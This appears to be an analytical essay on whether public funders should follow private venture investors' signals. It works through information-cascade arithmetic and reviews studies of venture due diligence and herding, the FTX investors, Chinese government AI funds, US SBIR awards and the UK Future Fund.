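The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no decisions. To estimate ρ, a funder needs the outcomes of many past investments, which can take a decade to emerge.

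Even a rough estimate of ρ helps a public funder that decides last. If it sees ten investors in a round and ρ is about 0.5, it should count them as roughly two opinions, or as one if nine of them relied entirely on the lead investor. Ten independent approvals from investors who are each right 70% of the time would make it 99.98% likely that the company is good, while ten approvals in the cascade above make it only about 75% likely.

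### Copying compared with checking

A public funder could copy a private investor, or it could also run its own check and fund only companies that pass both. Suppose again that half of companies are good, the investor is right 70% of the time, and the public check is right 65% of the time.

If the funder copies the investor, it approves 70% of good companies and 30% of bad ones. If it also requires companies to pass an independent check that passes 65% of good companies and 35% of bad ones, it approves only 0.3 × 0.35 = 10.5% of bad companies, but also only 0.7 × 0.65 = 45.5% of good ones.

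When the investor approves a company and the funder's own check rejects it, the company still has about a 56% chance of being good, because the investor is more reliable than the check. A funder that only wanted to be right as often as possible would therefore ignore its check, just as investors in a cascade ignore their own information. Obeying the check is worthwhile if the loss from funding a bad company is more than about 1.26 times the gain from funding a good one.

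The case for checking is stronger when the funder's budget is limited. Out of 1,000 applicants, the investor approves 500, and 280 of those also pass the check. If the funder can afford only 280 companies and picks them at random from the investor's 500, about 196 will be good. If it picks the 280 that passed the check, about 228 will be good. The check no longer reduces the total number of good companies funded, because the funder could not have funded all 500 anyway.

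These results hold only if the check's errors are independent of the investor's. The table shows how the results change as the two sets of errors become more correlated, assuming the correlation is the same for good and bad companies.

| Rule | Bad companies approved | Good companies approved | Share of approved companies that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the investor | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Require both, correlation 0 | 10.5% | 45.5% | 81% |
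| Require both, correlation 0.25 | 16% | 51% | 76% |
| Require both, correlation 0.5 | 21% | 56% | 72% |
| Require both, correlation 0.75 | 27% | 62% | 70% |
| Require both, highest possible correlation (0.89) | 30% | 65% | 68% |

At a correlation of about 0.72, the check stops improving the funder's choices, and above that it makes them slightly worse. At the highest possible correlation, it passes every bad company that the investor approved and still rejects some of the good ones. This could happen if officials base their check on the investor's report. A check that uses different evidence can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that relies on the investor's evidence.

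A funder that worries more about missing good companies than about funding bad ones could fund any company that the investor approves or that passes the check. If the two make errors independently, it would fund 89.5% of good companies, but also 54.5% of bad ones.

### When private investors follow the government back

A public funder is seldom the last investor, because companies raise money again. Later investors can see that the government took part, but if it copied an earlier investor, they may not realise that its approval adds no evidence.

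Suppose one investor approves a company and the government copies the decision. The company still has a 70% chance of being good. A later investor assumes the government ran an independent check that is right 65% of the time, so she puts the chance at 81%. Her own due diligence, which is right 70% of the time, then comes out unfavourable. She should now put the chance at 50% and be undecided, but because she has counted one judgement twice, she puts it at 65% and invests.

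The government may then treat the later investor's decision to invest as a reason to put in more money. The company now appears to have three endorsements, but only one came from favourable evidence, and the later investor's unfavourable evidence is no longer visible.

Economists call this kind of double-counting *correlation neglect*, and it can make a cascade much harder to stop. Investors who know others have been copying realize the evidence is weak, so a little bad news can change their minds. In one model that Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss in their review, people who greatly underestimate the amount of copying become more confident as the herd grows, and can eventually become certain of the wrong answer.

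Venture investors may well read outside support as evidence. *New Technology Assessment in Entrepreneurial Financing* (2016) suggests that they may treat wide public support in crowdfunding, where many people each put a small amount into a project, as a sign that a technology is feasible. In its example of smart locks, venture investors put money in after seeing the first company's early success. Thousands of customers who want a product provide new information about demand, but a government that has copied an investor does not.

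Later investors can still have good reasons to value the government's involvement. Public money gives a company more time before it runs out of cash, and a military customer may lead to future sales. These benefits make the company worth more without making its technology more likely to work.

### When following is the right choice

Following makes sense if the investor knows much more than the funder could find out. If the investor is right 90% of the time and the public check only 55%, a company that the investor approves and the check rejects still has an 88% chance of being good. The funder should then follow the investor unless the loss from backing a bad company is more than seven times the gain from backing a good one. The funder would need evidence beyond reputation that the investor is that accurate.

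Following the investor also makes sense when checks are expensive. In the earlier example, suppose that funding a good company gains £1 million and funding a bad one loses £2 million. The independent check, which is right 65% of the time, is worth £145,000 for each company the investor approves, so the funder should skip it if it costs more. If the loss were only £1 million, the check would be worth nothing, because the funder should invest whatever the result.

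But copying that saves one funder money can leave everyone poorly informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if investors in the basic cascade model must pay even a small amount for their own information, only the first one pays. Everyone else copies, so the whole sequence depends on one investor's check. Less-informed people also seem more willing to follow in practice. *Critical Market Crashes* cites a study of investment newsletters that found more herding among those with less precise private information.

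Copying is also safer when prices or amounts show how strongly investors believe in a company. A yes-or-no decision looks the same whether the investor was nearly certain or almost undecided, so later investors can learn more when earlier ones choose from a range of amounts. In one example in the review, each person's own information is right 70% of the time. Increasing the number of options from three to five cuts the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

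More options don't always help, though. When large errors are especially harmful, adding one middle option to a yes-or-no choice leads the first person to pick the middle whatever she knows, and everyone copies her. A round full of small, cautious investments may therefore reveal very little about what the investors know.

In stock markets, price changes also help prevent mistakes from spreading. When people rush to buy a share, its price rises to reflect what their buying suggests about its value. The next trader gains nothing by copying them at the higher price, so she has to use her own information to make a profit. Information cascades therefore don't form in the basic model of a competitive stock market.

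### Where venture markets differ from the models

Venture capital mostly lacks this protection. An investor who thinks the negotiated price is too high usually can't bet against the company, so her doubts may never affect that price. Investors may also value the same shares differently, for instance because some want control. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, such differences are plausible in privately held firms and can produce cascades even when prices adjust. A government that accepts the lead investor's valuation therefore shouldn't treat it like a stock market price.

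Investors' decisions are also harder to interpret when investors want different things. In the basic model, everyone gains equally from the right choice. But in the review's example, a vegetarian learns less from a meat-eater's choice of restaurant than from another vegetarian's. A government that wants a domestic supplier needs to know whether an investor backed a company for its factory or for the chance to sell the company abroad.

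Company funding also breaks the assumption that one investor's decision doesn't change what another earns. A start-up with more investors may survive longer, so each investor has a reason to join the others apart from any evidence about its quality. In the review's version of the cascade model, even a slight benefit of this kind makes the second investor copy the first. *Sequential Fundraising and Mutual Insurance* (2020) proves that herding can still occur in a model where investors consider what later investors will do.

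Investors can also choose when to act, whereas the basic model gives them a fixed order. If they can wait, the best-informed investor tends to move first because it has the least to gain from watching others. In one model in the review, everyone else then invests at once. A government official could mistake this burst of interest for many separate judgements, when it came from a single investor's information.

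It is hard to tell how much this happens in practice. *The temporal evolution of venture investment strategies in sector space* (2019) notes that venture investors influence each other through networks of shared deals, but that claims about herding usually rest on anecdotes.

Refusals are especially hard to study because, unlike in the basic model, they are mostly private. An official sees the funding round that closed but not the investors who declined. A cascade of refusals may be unable to start if nobody knows how many investors have already looked at a company, but people can often guess. The review describes patients waiting for a transplant who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. Investors can similarly guess that others have turned down a company that has spent a year looking for money. If the company is never funded, nobody finds out whether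 those refusals were justified.

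## How reliable is private due diligence?

In the cascade examples, each investor had a 70% chance of judging a company correctly. Nobody has measured that figure for real venture investors, but researchers have asked them how they decide, compared their choices with a computer's predictions, and tracked the results when many of them invested in the same industry at once.

### What venture investors check

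For *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019), Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. For each investment it makes, the typical firm considers about 100 companies, meets the managers of about 25 and starts formal due diligence on about four. The average deal takes 83 days, during which the firm calls ten references and spends 118 hours on due diligence. That is roughly two weeks' work for one person at these investors' usual hours. Early-stage investors spend only 81 hours.

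Much of the judgement is informal. In the survey, 44% of the investors said they often make "gut" decisions, 20% don't forecast a company's cash flow, and 9% use no financial metric at all. These habits are less careless than they sound, because forecasts for a company without revenue may be guesswork anyway. Only 11% analyse their own past investments quantitatively, which is more worrying. The others may remember which companies failed, but they have no systematic way to learn which of their checks predicted failure, so they could give a government only a rough impression of how accurate they are.

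According to Gompers and colleagues, investment firms occasionally offer terms before formal due diligence to secure a deal ahead of their rivals. Other investors refer about 20% of deals to them, so they don't always find companies independently.

Venture firms tend to put people above products when they choose investments. Founders and managers were the most important factor for 47% of firms, while 37% named something about the business, such as its product or market. Several later studies suggest that investors give founders too much weight.

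### Predictably bad investments

Diag Davenport, a behavioural scientist, tested whether a computer could have identified investors' worst deals in advance. His 2022 working paper, *Predictably Bad Investments*, covers every company that joined one of the top 100 accelerators and incubators (programmes that help start-ups get going) between 2009 and 2016. The sample included 16,054 companies and more than $9 billion of investment, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022). Selecting the companies before their outcomes were known kept later successes from dominating the sample.

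Davenport trained an algorithm to predict which companies would go public, merge, be acquired, or raise a Series C or later round, using their finances, founders' backgrounds and product descriptions. He trained it on the first five years of data and tested it on the last three, according to CXO Advisory's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* (2022). An investment counted as "predictably bad" if its predicted return was lower than the investor could easily have earned elsewhere, such as from an index of large American companies.

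About half of the investments were predictably bad by this standard. They cost investors 10 percentage points of return, or over $900 million, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022). Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* reports that only 5% of the companies the algorithm rated as poor investments exited successfully.

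Davenport's explanation is that investors rely too much on founders' backgrounds, such as where they studied and how many board seats they hold. Background does help predict success, but investors gave it more weight than the results justified, especially when they backed weak companies. In their better investments, they seemed to pay more attention to the product. These are correlations, so they don't prove that an impressive degree caused any particular bad decision.

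The finding that half of the deals were bad may also be too harsh. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, object that Davenport's data came from PitchBook, a commercial database that shows current information about a company rather than what investors knew when they decided. If a founder joined more boards after the company did well, for example, the algorithm could have learned from a fact that didn't exist at the time. Also, companies from two accelerators held over 70% of the market value in Davenport's data, and one of those accelerators ranked that high only because of Uber. An algorithm that helped investors avoid hundreds of failures could easily have left them poorer if it also made them miss one company as successful as Uber.

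### Judging companies that nobody funded

Investors can also be wrong when they turn a company down, but nobody can check how a company that every investor refused would have done with funding. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision researchers want to judge also determines which outcomes they can see.

Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used French administrative data on companies with and without venture funding. They found that investors backed some companies that performed predictably poorly and passed over others that performed predictably well. Investors favoured founders who were male, had attended elite schools and were based in Paris. Such founders did succeed more often, but investors exaggerated the difference.

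Investors can easily overestimate how well an elite degree predicts a founder's success. Suppose that 1% of companies become great successes, and that elite-school graduates founded 30% of these and 10% of the rest. An investor who looks at the successes will see many elite graduates. Yet only about 3% of the elite graduates' companies become great successes, and 70% of the great successes have other founders.

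The French data show how companies fared without venture money, but not how they would have fared with it. A company that did well anyway was probably a good one, although its owners may never have wanted an outside investor. Jang and Kaplan point out that Lyonnet and Stern don't know which companies the investors considered.

Jang and Kaplan avoided both this problem and Davenport's by obtaining the files of one venture firm in Chicago. The firm looked at 8,815 young companies from 2015 to 2021, studied 366 of them closely and invested in 114. It scored the 366 companies before anyone knew how they would turn out. Roughly 10% of all the companies it looked at later raised at least $10 million of venture capital, compared with 15% of those it studied closely and rejected and 32% of those it funded.

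So this firm could tell better companies from worse ones, although two-thirds of its choices still fell short of $10 million. Its scores for founding teams predicted which companies would raise their first $1 million, but not which would raise more than $10 million or survive. Its scores for product and market predicted both of those later outcomes better. A high team score therefore seems to be a better sign that other investors will like a company at first than that the company will eventually succeed.

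Money raised is a partly circular measure of success, since a company can raise a lot because investors are copying one another. The Chicago firm's own returns ease this concern. Its typical investment was worth three times what the firm had paid if the company reached $10 million, and only what it had paid otherwise.

### Do venture investors herd?

In interviews with Gompers and colleagues, some venture capitalists said they looked for "hot" sectors because they believed their own backers paid them to. Others said they avoided hot sectors on purpose, and a third group said they ignored whether a sector was hot.

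*Herd Behavior in Venture Capital Market* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly venture firms in China crowded into the same industry in each quarter from 2001 to 2017. Of the 1,665 later outcomes it examined, 59% were successful exits, and these were less common where there was more herding. If the model is a standard logistic regression, a typical increase in herding (one standard deviation) would lower the share of successful exits from 59% to about 50%. Copying may not explain the whole drop, because crowded industries may also attract weaker companies and leave too many of them competing for the same buyers. Herding was also stronger in industries that had so far received less investment, which investors presumably knew less about. Many strategic technologies fit that description.

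In *The Fast and The Curious* (2013), Bubna, Das and Hanouna studied what happens when venture firms move away from the fields they know. They sorted the investments of 9,895 firms between 1980 and 2010 into 20 categories, mostly by industry and region, and gave each firm a yearly "drift" score. A score of 0 means the firm's mix of investments stayed the same, and 1 means the new mix has nothing in common with the old one. A firm that went from investing only in biotechnology to splitting its money equally between biotechnology and computing would score 0.29.

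On average, firms that drifted from their usual investments had fewer or slower exits than firms that did not, mainly because experienced firms lost the advantage of their expertise. Firms that drifted with the crowd did significantly worse than those that went against it. Bubna and colleagues found that past performance did not predict drifting, which suggests that poor results did not cause it. So when several experienced investors enter a newly fashionable field together, their record in other fields is weak evidence that they have chosen well in this one.

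One company's large funding round can also lead to larger rounds at other companies. *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?*, a Bank of England working paper by Chahine and Daher (2025), compares each of 192,775 American rounds from 1980 to 2018 with the largest round in the same industry in the previous year. When that largest round was one standard deviation bigger, a company's own round was about 5–7% bigger, or up to about $1 million on the average round of $15 million. The link was stronger in hot markets. Chahine and Daher think founders use the largest round as a benchmark when they negotiate. A large round can therefore partly reflect a rival's success, which makes the amount a less reliable guide to how strongly investors believe in the company.

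Herding doesn't always hurt those who do it. *Herd behaviour in buyout investments* (Buchner, Mohamed and Schwienbacher, 2020) examined 878 buyout funds, which mostly buy mature companies. Funds that moved into the same industries as the largest funds had higher returns and lower risk. Funds that herded one standard deviation more had annual returns 2.8% higher if they moved at the same time as the largest funds, and 4.7% higher if they followed a year later. Mature companies have long financial records, so the leaders may have had better information to copy than venture investors usually do. The study also measured herding by industry, so followers still had to pick good companies within each one.

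### How FTX's investors missed the fraud

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. It raised about $1.8 billion from investors, who valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX went bankrupt within days. Bankman-Fried had secretly let Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, take billions of dollars of customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and the judge put the shareholders' losses at $1.7 billion.

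FTX's shareholders included some of the best-known venture capital firms. Sequoia Capital, which had invested about $214 million, told its own backers that it had run "rigorous" due diligence and added, "We are in the business of taking risk." Two months earlier, Sequoia had published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried on its website. The profile described Sequoia's partners sending each other excited messages about him during a video call in which he was playing a computer game.

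Public investors had also put money into FTX. Temasek, which is owned by the government of Singapore, invested $275 million, and Canada's Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested $95 million. Both did their own due diligence. Temasek said after the collapse that it had spent about eight months on this, roughly three times as long as the average deal took in the survey by Gompers and colleagues. Its staff had read FTX's audited accounts, which showed a profit, and had hired outside specialists to examine legal and cybersecurity risks. They had also interviewed employees, people in the industry and other investors.

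Most of these checks were unlikely to find the fraud. Accounts can show a profit even when customers' deposits are missing, and other investors could pass on only what FTX had told them. The auditors were a weak point too. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused one of them, Prager Metis, of falsely stating that its FTX audits met professional standards, and the firm settled without admitting or denying the allegation. Comparing what FTX owed its customers with what it held would have been a more direct test, although Bankman-Fried might have faked those records as well.

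At least one investor had noticed the warning signs. Matt Huang, co-founder of the venture firm Paradigm, testified at Sam Bankman-Fried's trial that he had worried about FTX's lack of a proper board and its ties to Alameda. Bankman-Fried assured him that Alameda got no special treatment, and Paradigm invested $278 million in total. Outsiders who saw that Paradigm had invested could not see that Huang had these concerns.

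Temasek wrote off its whole investment in FTX and admitted that its belief in Bankman-Fried's judgement and leadership appeared to have been "misplaced". In May 2023, after an internal review by a team that reported directly to the board, Temasek's chairman, Lim Boon Heng, said that FTX had intentionally hidden the fraud from investors and that Temasek's investment team had committed no misconduct. The team and senior management still accepted collective responsibility and took pay cuts, whose size Temasek did not disclose. Ontario Teachers' said that no due diligence process can uncover every risk, and that its loss was less than 0.05% of its assets.

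Failing alongside famous investors protected Temasek's reputation less than the theory of reputational herding would predict. Lawrence Wong, then Singapore's deputy prime minister, told parliament that the presence of investors such as Sequoia and BlackRock did not reduce the damage to Temasek's reputation.

### The case for trusting the best investors

One failure, even a spectacular one, is weak evidence of an investor's skill. More than half of venture investments lose money, and a few large successes provide most of the returns. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) cites a study of one venture firm in which about 8% of the investments produced about 55% of the gross returns. A fund that puts $1 million into each of 20 companies can lose everything on 19 and still quadruple its money if the last one returns $80 million. Sequoia defended itself this way, pointing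 out that the fund that lost $150 million on FTX had gains of about $7.5 billion on other companies.

The defence works better for small early investments than for FTX. An early investor can lose only what it paid but might make a hundred times as much, so it has good reason to focus on how large a company could become. By early 2022 FTX was already valued at $32 billion, and a tenfold return would have required it to reach $320 billion. Because investors had less to gain at that price, they had more reason to examine the risk of loss.

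Success in venture capital also tends to persist, which would be unlikely if it were all luck. Jackson and Strebulaev gathered data on over 100,000 people who had worked at American venture firms. An investor with five earlier successes was about 7 percentage points more likely to succeed with the next deal, an increase of 47% over the average. Just 5% of investors earned about 90% of the profits. Governments are therefore mistaken if they treat every venture firm's decision as equally good evidence, because a small group has most of the demonstrated ability.

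Some of this persistence comes from access to better deals. Founders with several offers can choose a famous investor, so famous investors see strong companies that others never get to consider. To test this, Jackson and Strebulaev used *Forbes* magazine's annual Midas List of the top 100 venture investors, comparing those who barely made the list with those who barely missed it and were presumably about as skilled. Over the next few years, those who made the list had about 10% more success relative to the average. Their new investments improved but their existing ones did not, which suggests that fame brought them better companies but did little to help them run the companies they already had.

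The experiment measures the effect of one increase in fame, so it doesn't show how much of the overall persistence comes from access. It also can't separate the effect of choosing good companies from the effect of helping them afterwards in the rest of the data. A star investor's presence may still be a good sign for a public funder, since it may mean that a sought-after company could choose among investors. But the star's record is much less informative about companies the star never saw, which are often the ones a government has to judge alone.

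### What the signal is about

Even the most accurate investors forecast only private profit, and they require high returns. Gompers and colleagues found that 63% of the firms they surveyed judged a deal by the multiple of their money they expected back, and 42% by its annual rate of return. Firms that named a required rate wanted 31% a year on average, which would nearly quadruple their money in five years.

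A company that makes a vital component for military radios and grows steadily by 10% a year would fail that test, however careful the investor was.

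## Do public funders herd, and do their results suffer?

If private investors overrate founders from famous schools and crowd into the same industries, a government that copies them will do the same. Such copying is hard to detect, because a public fund and a private one can choose the same company for separate reasons. Researchers have looked for signs of it in how governments design their programmes and in whether public or private investors invest first.

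### The trend-chasing test

The most direct test comes from Bai and colleagues, who ask whether the 755 programmes in their data are simply "trend-chasing", meaning that officials pursue the companies that look most profitable, as private investors do, rather than those that would do the public most good. Officials who need success stories have a reason to do this. Bai and colleagues cite the economist Scott Wallsten's complaint that evaluations of the American SBIR programme relied largely on such stories in its early decades.

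Bai and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because governments often accept worse terms than private investors get, which they wouldn't do if they only wanted to make money. Some programmes cap the government's profit or protect private investors against losses, and a grant gives the government no shares.

This is a good argument against the idea that governments maximise their own returns. It is weaker against the idea that officials want success stories, because a minister can boast about a successful company whether the state owns a fifth of it or none. Governments may even have to offer generous terms to get into a popular deal.

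Their other argument is that more effective governments involve private investors more often, whereas if trend-chasing were a way of gaming evaluations, it should be most common where governments work badly. Bai and colleagues found that when a country's score for government effectiveness was one standard deviation higher, its new programmes were 18–24% more likely to involve private investors. Matching requirements accounted for most of the difference.

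But this assumes that copying investors is a kind of misconduct. In the cascade models, everyone is honest and rational, yet they still copy each other. Capable officials who know the limits of their own knowledge may defer to investors more readily than incapable ones. Where auditors and journalists do their jobs, officials are also more likely to copy investors to avoid blame. The finding is also less statistically significant when larger programmes are given more weight, although the estimated effect is larger.

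Both arguments are therefore evidence against the profit motive for copying, but an official who cares only about public welfare could still copy investors because they seem to know more.

In the same paper, Bai and colleagues also found that a government was more likely to have a joint programme for an industry the year after venture investment in that industry rose in its country. This held after they allowed for worldwide trends in each industry, so a global boom, such as the one in internet companies, does not fully explain it. They conclude that public and private money complement each other, since a government can't co-invest where there are no investors. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if governments were herding into industries that private investors had recently favoured.

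Programmes that governments run alone could help to separate the two explanations, but the regression counts only joint programmes. If programmes without private partners also followed the previous year's investment, a need for partners couldn't be the reason. The answer matters because programmes last 11 years on average, so a government that starts one at the height of a fashion may still be running it long after investors have lost interest.

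Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how governments design programmes, not which companies receive the money. A government might choose biotechnology because investors like it but pick the companies entirely on its own judgement, or choose an unfashionable industry for its own reasons and let investors pick every company.

### Who moves first in Chinese AI?

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 Chinese government funds to individual companies, through up to four layers of intermediate funds. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. The paper defines AI companies broadly, as any whose registered business description contains a keyword from a list that includes "automation" and "big data".

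Public and private funds favoured similar industries. AI received 23% of the money invested by government funds and 21% of that invested by private funds, and four of the five sectors that received the most money were the same. Within AI, however, they backed different companies. Beraja and colleagues counted the major AI software products each company had made and found that, at the time of investment, the average privately backed company had produced three times as many as the average government-backed one. Private funds were also concentrated in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds were spread more evenly.

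Among companies that received both government and private investment, the government invested first about 71% of the time. If it had followed investor signals closely, it would usually have invested after private investors, and it would have backed firms with stronger records in places where those investors were already active.

The government-backed companies also increased their software production faster than the privately backed ones, by around 500% by the end of 2023. But the privately backed companies still produced more software in total, and a company that starts small needs less new output to reach a high growth rate. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from three to six grows by 100%. Neither comparison shows whether the government chose well, because nobody knows how the companies it backed would have grown without its money.

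The order of investments doesn't prove that private investors were following the government either, since government funds may simply prefer younger companies. Beraja and colleagues offer better evidence. They found that private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in a company directly than when public money had reached it through another fund. If private investors had only wanted the company to have more cash, the route shouldn't have mattered. The pattern was strongest among companies with weak records, where outsiders had little else to judge by.

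Beraja and colleagues suggest that government funds may be better at finding companies that fit future policy. A private investor who follows a government fund for this reason learns something useful about how officials will treat the company, but not necessarily anything about its technology. Beraja and colleagues also acknowledge that political connections and the chance to profit from corruption may attract some private investors.

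It is also unclear how many of its investments the government chose itself. Only about 20% of its investments in AI companies were direct. The rest went through other funds, some of them private. When a private manager picks a company with public money, the records show a government investment even though no official chose the company. Some of the 71% may therefore be cases of private investors following other private investors.

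### Which investors want the government as a partner?

Government funds may have backed companies with weaker records because stronger companies turned them down. Beraja and colleagues point out that a fund's portfolio depends on which companies accept its money as well as on which ones it wants.

*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) tested this kind of reluctance in a field experiment with private fund managers in China, who were choosing investors to supply their capital. Its main finding is that the average manager dislikes investors with government ties. The researchers showed managers invented profiles of possible investors and varied at random whether each investor had government ties. The managers knew their answers would be used to introduce them to real investors, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

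State-owned managers did not share the dislike, and the best-performing managers felt it most strongly. Answers to further questions suggested that they mainly worried about political interference in their decisions.

If the most successful managers are the least willing to work with the state, a government that wants to follow the best investors may end up following the others. That matters because about 5% of venture investors earned 90% of the profits in the American data described earlier. Most public venture money in China passes through intermediate funds, so the managers' preferences could affect a large share of it. The problem may be smaller in countries where officials interfere less, and a start-up short of cash may be less choosy than a successful fund manager.

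### Do companies with mixed funding do better?

The best-known international comparison is *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015), by Brander, Du and Hellmann. It found that companies with both public and private venture funding raised more money than those with only private funding, and much more than those with only public funding. They were also more likely to go public or be acquired, largely because they had raised more money. Countries with more public venture capital had more venture funding overall, which suggests public money mostly added to private money instead of replacing it.

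An earlier version of the paper, from 2010, found that companies did better than those with only private investors when the government supplied a moderate share of their funding, and worse when it supplied a large share. The poor results came mainly from investments made when private venture capital was plentiful. Public funds may make worse choices in a boom, when there are more investors to copy. Or good companies may not need government money in a boom, which leaves public funds with weaker ones.

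Companies with mixed funding may get better results through *selection*, because public funders picked companies that were already better. Suppose again that half of companies are good, that a private investor judges them correctly 70% of the time, and that a public funder's independent check is right 65% of the time. Among the companies the investor backs, 81% of those that pass the public check will be good, compared with 56% of those that fail it. If the public funder invests only in companies that pass, those with mixed funding will succeed far more often than those with only private funding, even if the public money achieves nothing.

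Selection of this kind would at least mean that the public funder wasn't just copying the investor. If it picked at random from the companies the investor had backed, 70% would be good, the same as among the investor's other choices. But a funder could also get better results by copying only the most skilled investors, so better results for mixed funding don't rule out signal-following.

Comparing co-funded companies with companies that raised nothing is even more misleading. In the example, 70% of the companies the investor backed are good, compared with 30% of those it refused. A public funder that copied the investor blindly could claim that its companies were 40 percentage points more likely to succeed, even though its money made no difference.

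Comparing whole countries avoids some of these problems. Bai and colleagues found that after a government started its first programme to finance new companies, the country's applications for US patents rose by about 41% relative to countries without one. The increase became statistically significant in the third year, with no clear sign of it before the programme began. This suggests public funding can increase innovation, although the same governments may have introduced other helpful policies at about the same time. The estimate also combines programmes that follow private investors with programmes that don't, so it can't show which approach works better.

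### What happens when officials choose first?

Ordinary SBIR awards allow a better test of whether public money helps, because officials rank the applicants and fund those above a cut-off. Companies just above the cut-off should be similar to those just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity design*.

Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studied small-business awards from the US Department of Energy. A Phase I award, typically worth $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. It also increased patenting and revenue. The much larger Phase II awards had no such effects, partly because successful companies tended to turn to private investors instead of applying for more government money.

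A Phase I award could attract investors in two ways. It could certify the company's quality, if investors believed that the department's experts had chosen well. Or it could pay for a prototype, which would let investors see whether the technology worked. Howell concluded that the prototype was the more likely explanation. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) cites Santoleri and colleagues' study of European research grants, which also found that the money mattered more than the certification.

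This difference matters for herding because an investor who treats an award as a certificate is following the government's judgement, which may be wrong. If the investor examines a prototype instead, they have new evidence and can decide that the government was wrong to pay for it.

Howell and colleagues then compared two kinds of Phase I competition at the US Air Force. In Conventional competitions, officials asked for something specific, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In Open competitions, which began in 2018, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Both used the same review process, in which three evaluators independently scored each application. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before.

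The table shows how much winning changed a company's chance of each later outcome, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 | No clear effect |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | No clear effect |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 (weak evidence) |
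| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | No clear effect | +9.3 (weak evidence) |

Open awards did better even though they were worth about $50,000, a third as much as Conventional ones. The estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two kinds of award is more reliable than the exact sizes of the effects.

Open competitions attracted younger companies and more from places like Silicon Valley, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the whole result. Companies that had earlier applied to Conventional competitions also benefited from winning Open ones. When a Conventional competition was less specific than usual, winning it had a better effect on patents. Howell and colleagues think openness helped because companies could tell the Air Force about useful technologies it hadn't known about. If so, a government can learn a lot by asking companies directly, without waiting to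 see which ones investors choose.

#### The second award

Investor signals seem to matter much more when companies apply for Phase II. About half of all applicants won, but every applicant that had raised venture capital in the 12 months after its Phase I award won. Howell and colleagues note that evaluators treat venture capital as one measure of commercial potential, and that investors can help a company with its application.

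This doesn't necessarily mean that the Air Force relied too much on investors. If officials can fund half of the applicants, and companies with venture capital are better than average, funding every company with venture capital may be sensible. But Howell and colleagues suggest that investors may put money in after Phase I partly because they expect the company to win a Phase II award, which is worth about $830,000 on average. If so, officials risk the same double-counting as with the Strategic Breakthrough Awards.

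Howell and colleagues found that winning a Phase II award had no clear effect on later contracts, venture capital or patents in Conventional competitions, the only ones with enough data to test. One possible reason is that investors had already acted on the expected award, so its benefits showed up as an effect of Phase I. The Air Force matched private money in some later Open competitions. Matching made venture investment more likely, but Open winners raised more venture capital even when no match was available.

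### The UK Future Fund

The British government's Future Fund was probably about as close as a real programme gets to purely following private investors. It opened in May 2020, when the pandemic had made it hard for young companies to raise money, and closed to new applications at the end of January 2021. A company could borrow between £125,000 and £5 million if private investors put in at least as much, according to the British Business Bank (2023), which ran the scheme. Companies had to meet some basic conditions, such as having raised money from outside investors before, but officials did not judge whether each business was likely to succeed. The fund lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies, an average of about £960,000 each.

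The government also let investors set the price of its shares. It gave each company a convertible loan, which would turn into shares when the company next sold shares to investors, at a discount to the price they paid. If they paid £10 a share and the discount was 20%, a £1 million loan would buy 125,000 shares at £8 each. The British Business Bank explains that using convertible loans meant nobody had to value the companies during the pandemic. The fund therefore relied on one group of investors to choose its companies and a later group to price them.

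Quinn reports in *Covid Era Future Fund Claims Growth, But at Steep Cost to Taxpayers* that the Bank's chief executive warned at the start that the scheme would attract only "second-tier" companies that couldn't find investment elsewhere. The matching requirement was supposed to keep out weak companies, but investors who already owned part of a company could provide the match, so it was weaker evidence of the company's quality than it looked.

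Suppose that an investor's existing stake will be worth £5 million if a company survives and nothing if it fails, and that £2 million of new money would give the company a 30% chance of survival. Ignoring the value of any new shares, the investor would gain £1.5 million on average from the new money, so it wouldn't make sense to provide the full £2 million alone. If the government pays half, the investor can spend £1 million to gain an average of £1.5 million. The government's offer has then prompted the private investment that the government relies on as a signal, even though the company is more likely to fail than to survive.

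The fund's portfolio also matched the wider equity market geographically, with 59% of its companies in London, according to the British Business Bank's *Final Future Fund data shows scheme completed £1.14bn of Convertible Loan Agreements*. One would expect this when private investors choose every company.

#### How the companies did

By one count in *Times* reports that Quinn cites, the fund lent £282 million to 340 companies that later folded, about 29% of the companies and a quarter of the money. Over five years the fund had recovered £75 million and lost £250 million.

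Most ordinary venture investments lose money too, so these figures don't show that the fund chose unusually badly. If the government recovered nothing from the failed companies, its other £858 million of loans would have to grow in value by about a third to return the original £1.14 billion.

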